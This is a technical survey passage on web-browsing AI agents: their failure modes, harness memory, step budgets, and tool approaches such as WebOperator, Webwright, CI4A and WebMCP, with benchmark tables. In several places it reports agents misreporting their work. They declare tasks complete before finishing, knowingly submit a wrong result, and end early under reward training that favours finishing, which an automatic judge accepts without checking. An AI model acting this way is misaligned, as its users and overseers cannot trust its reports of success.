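**Repeated actions** are the most common failure in Wang and colleagues' analysis of WebArena. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort failed attempts by fixed rules, counting an attempt as stuck if it kept repeating an action or a short sequence. Stuck attempts made up 42–49% of failures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of the open model Gemma 3 12B. The sorting matched human labels in 37 of 40 test cases. GPT-4 was already repeating actions in 2023, so the problem has affected several generations of models.

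**Forgotten constraints** can ruin an otherwise good attempt. In WebChoreArena, Gemini sometimes ignored an instruction to consider only products with more than five reviews. Gaur and Lane suspect that agents lose track of the original instruction as text from successive pages accumulates. In their invented example, the user wants wireless headphones under $200 and the agent starts to buy a wired pair for $350. They didn't measure how often this happens.

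Agents also break constraints they haven't forgotten. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to find a GitHub repository from 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote in its reasoning that the year was wrong, and submitted it anyway.

**Lost intermediate results** are common when a task's data is spread over several pages. One WebChoreArena task asked how many times the user had posted in each forum. Gemini miscounted, started again, and couldn't reconcile the new numbers with its earlier notes. In another attempt, it reached the second page of a list but treated it as the first. It also made noticeably more arithmetic errors when it added or multiplied more than fifteen numbers. Access to an online calculator barely helped, because Gemini used it in only 41 of 215 calculation tasks.

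Agents sometimes **stop early** and leave part of the data unread. When Gemini had to count how many issues in a GitLab project had at least two comments, it stopped after looking at only a few pages. On four of the seven Odysseys tasks where GPT-5.4 met none of the requirements, it wrote a detailed and correct plan, then ended the attempt within a few steps.

**False claims of completion** are harder to notice because the agent reports success. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the agent had to change an address. It saw the desired address in the address book and declared the task complete, although it still had to click a button and make the change.

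Training an agent out of loops can make false endings more common. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with extra rewards for reaching intermediate goals, such as opening the right report. A second model estimates progress $P$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward for a step is:

$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)]$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary reward for finishing the task, $s_t$ is the record up to step $t$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress reward. A step that makes no estimated progress gets no extra reward. The success rate on all 812 WebArena tasks rose from 18.8% to 30.4%, and the stuck rate fell from about 33% to 21%, but wrong endings rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues suggest that training rewards successful endings so strongly that the agent tries to finish without being sure. The automatic judge used in training also tends to accept the right final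 page without checking the details of the answer.

Agents often **run out of steps** because they do too much research. Opus reached the 100-step limit on 39% of Odysseys tasks. Even with a limit of 200, it spent 140 steps of one attempt comparing a hotel's rates for every weekend in May, looked up baseball games, and never wrote the trip summary the user had requested.

### What the harness can carry forward

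Harnesses can carry several kinds of record from one step to the next:

| Record | What it preserves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| past actions | what the agent has tried | omits what the pages contained |
| past reasoning | why the agent acted | can preserve a mistaken belief |
| notes | prices, counts, names | the model must know what it will need |
| full past pages | everything the agent received | uses many tokens at every step |
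| changes between pages | what each action altered | can be nearly a whole page after a navigation |
| a plan | what remains to be done | can go out of date |

In WebChoreArena's version of BrowserGym, the model can write a note with every action. With AgentOccam, it has to use a separate step for the `note` command to save anything that the shortened page history omits. Miyai and colleagues think this explains why AgentOccam did badly on tasks that require many facts at once. But BrowserGym also allowed several actions per step, which AgentOccam didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

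Enomoto and colleagues ran a more controlled test on WorkArena's 330 tasks. They always showed the model the current accessibility tree and varied how many earlier trees it received. In one version, they replaced nine earlier trees with only the characters that changed between steps.

| Model and setting | No past pages | Last 4 pages | Last 9 pages | Changes over 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
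| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 53.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 43.0% | 43.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 16,384 thinking tokens | 45.5% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 128 thinking tokens | 28.5% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 33.6% | 37.6% | 40.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
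| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 20.0% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.2% |
| *average input per step, GPT-5.1 at high effort* | *6,720 tokens* | *26,184 tokens* | *39,011 tokens* | *13,670 tokens* |

Most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance, but scores improved in all nine settings with a history of nine full pages, by 4.3 points on average. A history of only the changes gave an average gain of 3.7 points and added about 7,000 tokens per step, compared with about 32,000 for the full pages. At GPT-5.1's price, history raises the input cost of ten steps from about 8 cents to 17 cents with the changes and 49 cents with the full pages. The changes seem like better value for most of these models. Gemini with the small thinking budget is the clear exception, since it gained 10.9 points from full pages and only 4.8 from changes.

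Enomoto and colleagues also measured how often an agent exactly repeated its previous action. Agents that repeated fewer actions succeeded more often, and including history tended to reduce repetition, especially in models with little room for reasoning. The link between repetition and success is a correlation, and some repetition is legitimate, such as scrolling twice. Because tasks were limited to 15 steps, the experiment doesn't show how useful history is in a task of 100 steps.

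### More steps or more thinking

Shen and colleagues asked whether an agent should use extra computation for longer reasoning or for more actions. They tested Gemma 3 12B on a sample of 62 WebArena tasks, with a limit of 30 steps. Whenever the agent marked a task complete, the harness prompted it to check again and let it continue browsing. The success rate rose from 23.8% to at least 28%, a gain of about three tasks. Using a similar number of tokens for longer reasoning, or for sampling several actions and taking a vote, added less than 3 percentage points.

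Their explanation is that reasoning only reworks information the model already has, while another action can bring new information. In the address example, asking the model to check again was enough for it to notice its mistake. The agent changed its action after about a quarter of these requests. Repeated requests could also confuse it into replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, and the success rate on map tasks fell.

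Shen and colleagues then trained Gemma to use extra steps well. In each round, the agent attempted a batch of tasks, and they trained it on the attempts that a judge considered successful. They compared fixed step limits with a limit that grew from 10 to 30:

| Gemma 3 12B | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 18.3% | 55.8% |
| trained with a fixed limit of 10 steps | 23.8% | 59.1% |
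| trained with a fixed limit of 30 steps | 19.0% | 45.2% |
| trained with a growing limit | 26.1% | 64.8% |

Training with a long step limit from the start worked badly because a successful 30-step attempt can contain many useless actions, and training rewards all of them. In a smaller experiment with a 20-step limit, the agent at first learned to go back or try random links. When the limit grew during training, it first learned direct routes and then when to explore. In one attempt, it had to find the baking temperature for a well-reviewed apple pie. It abandoned a recipe behind a pop-up it couldn't close, tried another that gave no temperature, and returned to the list to find a third.

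The trained agent took more steps but wrote less reasoning at each one, which offset some of the extra computation. It also started over too often. When an action failed, it sometimes returned to the Bing search page instead of trying a menu or filter on the current site.

### WebOperator: searching with a way back

WebOperator generates several possible actions and keeps the unused ones as alternatives. Each round works roughly like this:

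1. The model proposes three actions, with a different selection of past information in the prompt for each.
2. The harness rejects actions that can't work, such as clicking a disabled button, and merges duplicates.
3. A scoring model estimates how useful each action is.
4. The harness adds the actions to a short list of untried ones, which can include actions from earlier pages, and chooses the next.

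To try an action from an earlier page, the harness opens a second tab and goes to the nearest URL from which it can rebuild that page. It repeats the necessary clicks and typing, and compares the page with a stored copy before each action. If they differ, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab unchanged.

This is safe only if the repeated actions have no lasting effect. WebOperator therefore treats clicking most buttons, or pressing Enter, as potentially irreversible, with exceptions for labels such as "search" or "back". It tries safe actions first. After an action, it checks the browser's network requests. A GET request normally only retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change it. If the action seems to have changed something, WebOperator discards all the earlier pages and starts a new search from the current one.

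WebOperator's check before the click is cautious, and its later check confirmed only about 37% of the actions the first one had flagged. The later check comes too late to prevent harm. If the agent orders the wrong lamp, WebOperator can avoid returning to a cart that no longer exists, but it can't cancel the order.

Dihan and colleagues measured the effect of the parts by adding them one at a time, using GPT-4o on 155 tasks:

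| Version | Tasks completed | Average actions generated |
|---|---|---|
| plain agent | 74 | 9.3 |
| with invalid actions removed | 83 | 8.7 |
| with several varied proposals per step | 85 | 25.3 |
| with simple tree search | 80 | 24.8 |
| complete WebOperator | 93 | 31.3 |

Rejecting invalid actions accounted for almost half of the total gain and slightly reduced the number of actions. The rest of the system completed ten more tasks but generated 3.6 times as many actions. Simple tree search did worse than no search, though the five-task difference could be due to chance. On the full benchmark, the success rate rose from 24.4% with a budget of 5 search steps to 54.6% with 20. On sites that change constantly, the stored copies may never match, in which case the system loses most of its ability to go back.

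### HintNavigator: knowing when to go back

*Navigating the Infinite Dynamic Web Space* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HintNavigator, which has no search tree and divides the agent's history between two helper models. One keeps a summary of facts from the pages. The other reads the record of actions and reasoning, then writes a short hint about what to do next. The main model chooses its action based on the current page, the facts and the hint.

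For example, an agent looking for the number of reviews in a store's back office might open "Reports" and find nothing. The hint tells it to go back and try "Marketing". Mo and colleagues tested this on WebArena with Qwen2.5 72B:

| Agent or memory | Attempts that included backtracking | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| plain agent | 6.9% | 16.0% |
| AgentOccam with a judge | 24.8% | 28.6% |
| facts and the raw record of actions | 39.0% | 28.5% |
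| hint only | 37.0% | 30.1% |
| facts and hint (HintNavigator) | 40.8% | 36.5% |

For comparison, studies of web browsing published in 2001 and 2007 found a rate of 30–50% for people. But frequent backtracking isn't enough. The version with the raw record of actions backtracked almost as often as HintNavigator, but its task completion rate was 8 percentage points lower, so the hint probably helps the agent choose a better route after it returns. Using the hint takes three model calls per step instead of one.

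HintNavigator completed only 4 of the 48 tasks that involve more than one site. Mo and colleagues suspect that facts from one site interfere with work on another. They also examined 100 failures and found four types: misreading the goal, failing to extract all the information, failing to recover from a wrong path, and misjudging whether the task was complete. Each type accounted for 19 to 32 of the failures, so better backtracking would prevent only some of them.

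### What extra steps don't fix

A higher step limit helps only if the agent can use the extra steps to make progress. When Jang and colleagues doubled the Odysseys limit to 200 steps, Opus 4.6 rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. Qwen3.5-9B completed one of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and no others by step 200. It mostly switched between tabs without making progress.

The extra steps take time and money even when they work. Jang and colleagues estimate that 100 steps with Opus take about 30 minutes and cost $2.50, so an attempt that used all 200 steps would take about an hour and cost $5 at the same rate. GPT-5.4 makes fewer model calls by issuing about two actions at a time, such as typing a query and pressing Enter.

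The paper calculates that Opus would complete at most 86% of the tasks even if every attempt that ran out of steps could continue until it succeeded. In some of the remaining failures, Opus collected plenty of information but never produced the requested document. In others, it abandoned a slow method that was working for a faster one that didn't. On a task about clinical trials, for example, it opened seven or eight relevant pages, then switched to fetching the data with a script. The document stayed empty, and the attempt met none of the task's seven requirements.

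Tasks with many parallel parts were also difficult. When surveying academic programmes, Opus used about 175 steps on Indiana University and had too few left to compare it with the others. Jang and colleagues suggest dividing such work among several agents, but didn't test this.

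## Replacing single clicks with scripts and tools

An agent can also complete a long task in fewer steps if each step does more. Suppose it is June and an agent needs a sales report for 1 January to 31 March. The form has two pop-up calendars that open at the current month. To set the first date, the agent opens the calendar, clicks back five months and clicks the day, which takes seven steps. The second date takes five. If each step succeeds independently 98% of the time, the agent sets both dates correctly in 78% of attempts. A single command that sets both dates would succeed in 98% of attempts if it were as reliable as one click.

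The command also lets the agent read the page once instead of 12 times. The agent doesn't have to identify an unlabelled arrow or click a date before a script rebuilds the calendar. But a larger command doesn't help a model that has chosen the wrong dates, and it gives the model fewer chances to notice the mistake.

Who writes these larger commands depends on the system. In CI4A, the developers of a component library write them, in Microsoft's Webwright, the model does, and in WebMCP, a proposed browser feature, the site's own developers do.

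### CI4A: controls that accept commands

Many websites are built from libraries of ready-made components, such as menus, tables and date pickers. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CI4A*, modified 23 kinds of component in one such library, Ant Design, so that agents can operate them directly. A call works like this:

1. When a date picker appears on the page, it registers itself in the browser's JavaScript environment and adds an identifier to its DOM element.
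2. The harness finds the identifier and replaces that part of the accessibility tree with a description of the component. The description gives its current state, its operations, and rules such as the required date format.
3. The model issues a command such as `call("datepicker", "setValue", "2025-12-31")`.
4. The register checks that the component still exists, is enabled and accepts the value. It then runs the operation or returns a specific error.
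5. If no operation fits, the agent clicks and types as usual.

The state comes from the component's data in memory, so it can include content that the page hasn't displayed yet. One example is the options in a cascader, a nested list in which the user picks a province, then a city, then a district. Ordinary agents have to open each level to read the next, and averaged 4.2 steps with 74% accuracy. Eous, the agent that Qiu and colleagues built for CI4A, received all the options at once and averaged 1.1 steps with 100% accuracy.

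They tested Eous on 182 WebArena tasks:

| Agent | Model | Input | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena's original agent | GPT-5 | tree | 26.4% | 10.0 |
| AgentOccam | GPT-5 | tree | 69.2% | 9.4 |
| AgentOccam | GPT-5 | tree and screenshot | 70.3% | 10.4 |
| Midscene | Seed-1.8 | screenshot | 61.5% | 13.0 |
| Eous | GPT-5 | tree with component descriptions | 75.3% | 4.2 |
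| Eous | GPT-5 | marked screenshot with component descriptions | 86.3% | 4.7 |

The number of steps fell by more than half in both versions. With only the tree as input, Eous completed 11 more tasks than AgentOccam, but two separate samples of this size would differ by that much by chance about one time in five. The 16-point lead appears only when Eous also gets a marked screenshot. The table doesn't show how much of that lead the component commands caused, because Eous also has its own system for planning and checking its work, and there is no run of Eous without the commands.

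These scores are not comparable to the 74.3% that WebTactix reached on WebArena. Qiu and colleagues used fewer than a quarter of WebArena's 812 tasks, and they rebuilt the sites' pages with Ant Design because the original pages had no components that could accept commands. The rebuilt pages had a 34% deeper accessibility tree, which may have made the tasks harder for the other agents. They also gave Eous commands that no agent has on the ordinary WebArena sites.

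Eous outperformed the other agents most on tasks where the baseline needed more than ten steps. It completed 74.3% of these with screenshots and 51.4% with the accessibility tree, while the other agents averaged about 37%. Part of this gap comes from the grouping, since a task can count as long because the baseline got stuck on it, and so the baseline will tend to do badly in that group.

### Webwright: the model writes a script

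*Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) gives the model a computer terminal instead of a list of browser commands. At each step the model writes a shell command, which can run a Playwright script of any length. The harness returns the script's output, with any error messages and screenshots. The model can start a browser, explore pages, close it, and start again with a better script.

For the sales report, the script might contain these lines, provided that the date fields accept typing:

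```python
page.get_by_label("From").fill("2026-01-01")
page.get_by_label("To").fill("2026-03-31")
page.get_by_role("button", name="Show report").click()
page.screenshot(path="report.png")
```

The first three lines find their targets by label, role and name, so missing labels can cause problems here too. A script can avoid these problems by searching the HTML.

The model often reported success before it had finished, so Webwright makes it rerun its final script in an empty folder, save logs and screenshots, and evaluate the result before it can end the task. The harness also condenses the history into a summary every 20 steps.

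GPT-5.4 completed 86.7% of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 84.7%, with up to 100 steps per task and an automatic judge. The six-task difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 cost an average of $2.37 per task and Opus $6.09, although Opus used fewer steps (21.9 against 26.3). Most tasks ended within 50 steps, and raising the limit from 50 to 100 added only three or four percentage points.

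Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 as an ordinary screenshot agent, and Webwright beat it at every level of difficulty. However, OpenAI reported a score of 92.8% for GPT-5.4 with screenshots on the same benchmark, higher than Webwright's. The judges and harnesses may differ, so the advantage of scripts on these tasks is uncertain.

The evidence is stronger for long tasks. On Odysseys, GPT-5.4 completed 60.1% of tasks with Webwright, against 33.5% as a screenshot agent. Both were limited to 100 steps, but one Webwright step can run a whole script, so Webwright can do much more browsing within that limit.

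A finished script can become a command-line tool with arguments. A script that found a desk lamp under $40 could take the product and price limit as inputs, then be used to search for a chair under $60. Other agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, can run the same tool. Lu and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, could choose suitable tools and complete tasks on sites where Webwright had already built more than five tools. If a script costs $2.37 to write and ten people use it, the writing costs about 24 cents per person.

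Scripts stop working when pages change, sometimes without an error. If the lamp shop renames "Add to Cart" to "Add to Basket", a script that looks for the old name stops, and the agent can repair it. If the shop starts printing a crossed-out old price above the current one, a script that reads the first price on each card keeps running and returns wrong prices. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that agents need ways to test stored scripts before using them, detect silent failures, and retire scripts that no longer work.

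### WebMCP: the site declares its tools

With WebMCP, a page tells the browser which functions an agent may call. This tool for the sales report adapts an example from *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "set_date_range",
  description: "Show the sales report for a range of dates",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      from: { type: "string", description: "First day, YYYY-MM-DD" },
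      to: { type: "string", description: "Last day, YYYY-MM-DD" }
    },
    required: ["from", "to"]
  },
  async execute({ from, to }) {
    await showReport(from, to);  // the site's own code
    return { content: [{ type: "text", text: "Report updated" }] };
  }
});
```

The agent asks the browser for the page's tools and receives the name, description and input schema, which lists the arguments. It then calls the tool with two dates. The browser runs the `execute` function inside the page, and the agent receives the text that the function returns.

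A WebMCP tool uses the page's open session, so the user can watch the page change and take over at any point. An ordinary MCP server runs separately from the page and needs its own login. Chrome for Developers suggests a date-picking tool as one use of WebMCP.

### The WindTunnel test

WindTunnel compares WebMCP with agents that read pages. Nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), dated 20 August, covers 49 tasks on eight sites, including a shop, an appointment system and an invoicing program. There were ten methods and at least three attempts per task with each. The results identify the models only by family:

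| Method | Success rate | Median cost per task | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebMCP, Claude | 98% | $0.011 | 4,504 | 8 s |
| WebMCP, Gemini | 98% | $0.004 | 4,453 | 7 s |
| WebMCP, GPT | 97% | $0.005 | 2,584 | 7 s |
| DOM and screenshot, Browser Use | 94% | $0.091 | 44,715 | 24 s |
| screenshots, GPT | 91% | $0.038 | 16,315 | 23 s |
| screenshots, Gemini | 88% | $0.020 | 23,857 | 34 s |
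| screenshots, Claude | 86% | $0.108 | 46,347 | 45 s |
| accessibility tree, Stagehand | 84% | $0.026 | 14,541 | 22 s |

Two more WebMCP methods scored 97% and 98%. Overall, WebMCP solved 97% of attempts, against 84% to 94% for the others. It was about 6 times cheaper on tasks of one or two steps and nearly 12 times cheaper on tasks of 8 to 15 steps. The savings grew with task length because the other agents reread the page at every step.

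The accessibility tree came last, but only one harness, Stagehand, used it alone. Stagehand did well where the answer was in the page's structure. When asked which services a studio offers, it succeeded in all six attempts, while the three screenshot agents failed all 15 of theirs. The services were probably in a closed drop-down list, whose options the tree can include.

WebMCP did not raise the success rate on the four longest tasks. One of these was to buy a T-shirt and check out as a guest. The five WebMCP methods failed 25 times, including all 21 attempts at this task, while the screenshot agents using GPT and Gemini completed the purchase every time. The results don't explain the failures, but a missing or faulty checkout tool would fit, since the WebMCP attempts ended after few tokens and even the best models failed.

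Nekuda has a commercial interest in the result, since the startup's main product, AgentLane, helps sites manage their WebMCP tools, according to Agentic Web News' *Nekuda's WebMCP bet* (2026). The eight sites run mostly open-source software, and someone presumably added tools to them for the test. If those tools were written with the tasks in mind, they would help WebMCP more than the tools on an ordinary site.

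Nekuda also assembled its results from 42 separate runs and rescored some of them afterwards. It kept the three attempts in each set together and recorded where each set came from, but choosing among runs can still favour one method by accident. Some checks are loose for every method. When the task is to add a black T-shirt in size M to the cart, the check only tests whether the database contains one cart, so the wrong size would pass.

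Shopify ran a smaller test of its checkout tools, reported in *Why WebMCP matters* (Weiss, 2026). WebMCP succeeded in all 60 attempts and ordinary browser automation in 56 of 60. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. WebMCP was also 2.7 times faster and 58% cheaper. Weiss worked on Shopify's WebMCP tools, so this test isn't independent either, but both tests found large savings in time and money.

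### Where the standard stands

WebMCP is still a draft, but it is already in live products. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were adding it to their products by August 2026. The draft has editors from Microsoft and Google. According to the status note in the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, it is neither a W3C standard nor on W3C's formal track to become one.

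| Browser or agent | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrome | trial in versions 149 to 156, with release planned for 157 |
| Edge | trial, with a listed end date of 17 November |
| ChatGPT Desktop | supported |
| Firefox | undecided |
| Safari | opposed |

Early adopters of WebMCP have had to rewrite their code. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, lists several functions that the editors removed or replaced during the year. The whole interface also moved from one browser object to another. W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews proposals for new web features, was still discussing WebMCP in October.

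### Better pages or separate tools

Safari's developers announced in June that they oppose WebMCP. In a statement quoted in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026), they argue that if agents struggle with a page, its HTML and ARIA need fixing. Those fixes would also help people who use screen readers, whereas WebMCP's tools aren't designed for assistive software.

They have a point about the sales report. If the form used HTML's own date fields, an agent could set each date with one `fill` command, so much of the saving doesn't require a new standard. But better labels and roles don't shorten a task that requires comparing 200 lamps across many pages, whereas a search tool that accepts precise criteria could do that in one call. In W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), WebMCP's developers similarly describe better HTML semantics as a separate, complementary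 problem.

Safari's developers also object that an agent still chooses tools by their names and descriptions, which can be ambiguous or false. The specification acknowledges this, according to hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*. A misleading tool name is equivalent to MERJ's swapped "Save" and "Cancel" labels, but it could do more damage. A tool called `save_order` might place the order in a single call, with no intermediate page where the agent could notice the mistake.

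### Upkeep and fallback

Sites have to write the tools, test them, and update them whenever the underlying functions change. InfoQ (2026) gives recommended limits of 500 characters for a tool's description and 1,500 for its output. It also notes that agents still need accurate information, such as store policies and who qualifies for an offer. Testing is difficult because developers can try their tools with a plain model but, as Weiss points out, not with real agents, which add their own prompts and security checks. Sites also have no standard way to learn whether a visitor's agent achieved what the visitor wanted.

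CI4A's adaptation work covers more sites, since one modified library can serve every site that uses it. But Qiu and colleagues admit that adapting a library by hand is laborious, and sites built with other libraries don't benefit.

A shop could start with a few tools. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) cites figures from the security company HUMAN showing that 79% of agents' visits were to product and search pages and only 2.3% to checkout and payment. Le Hegaret also thinks MCP endpoints are unlikely ever to be as numerous as websites. WebMCP makes tools easier to add to an existing page, but most sites would still have to choose to add them.

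Agents therefore still need to be able to read pages and click. Script-writing agents need this fallback, as Eous does, and Lu and colleagues expect them to use it on unfamiliar or unstable pages. Even a shop with good tools may have gaps. If its card form is in an iframe from a payment company, the agent can use tools there only if the payment company has built them and both sites' settings allow access. Otherwise, the agent has to fill in the form field by field.
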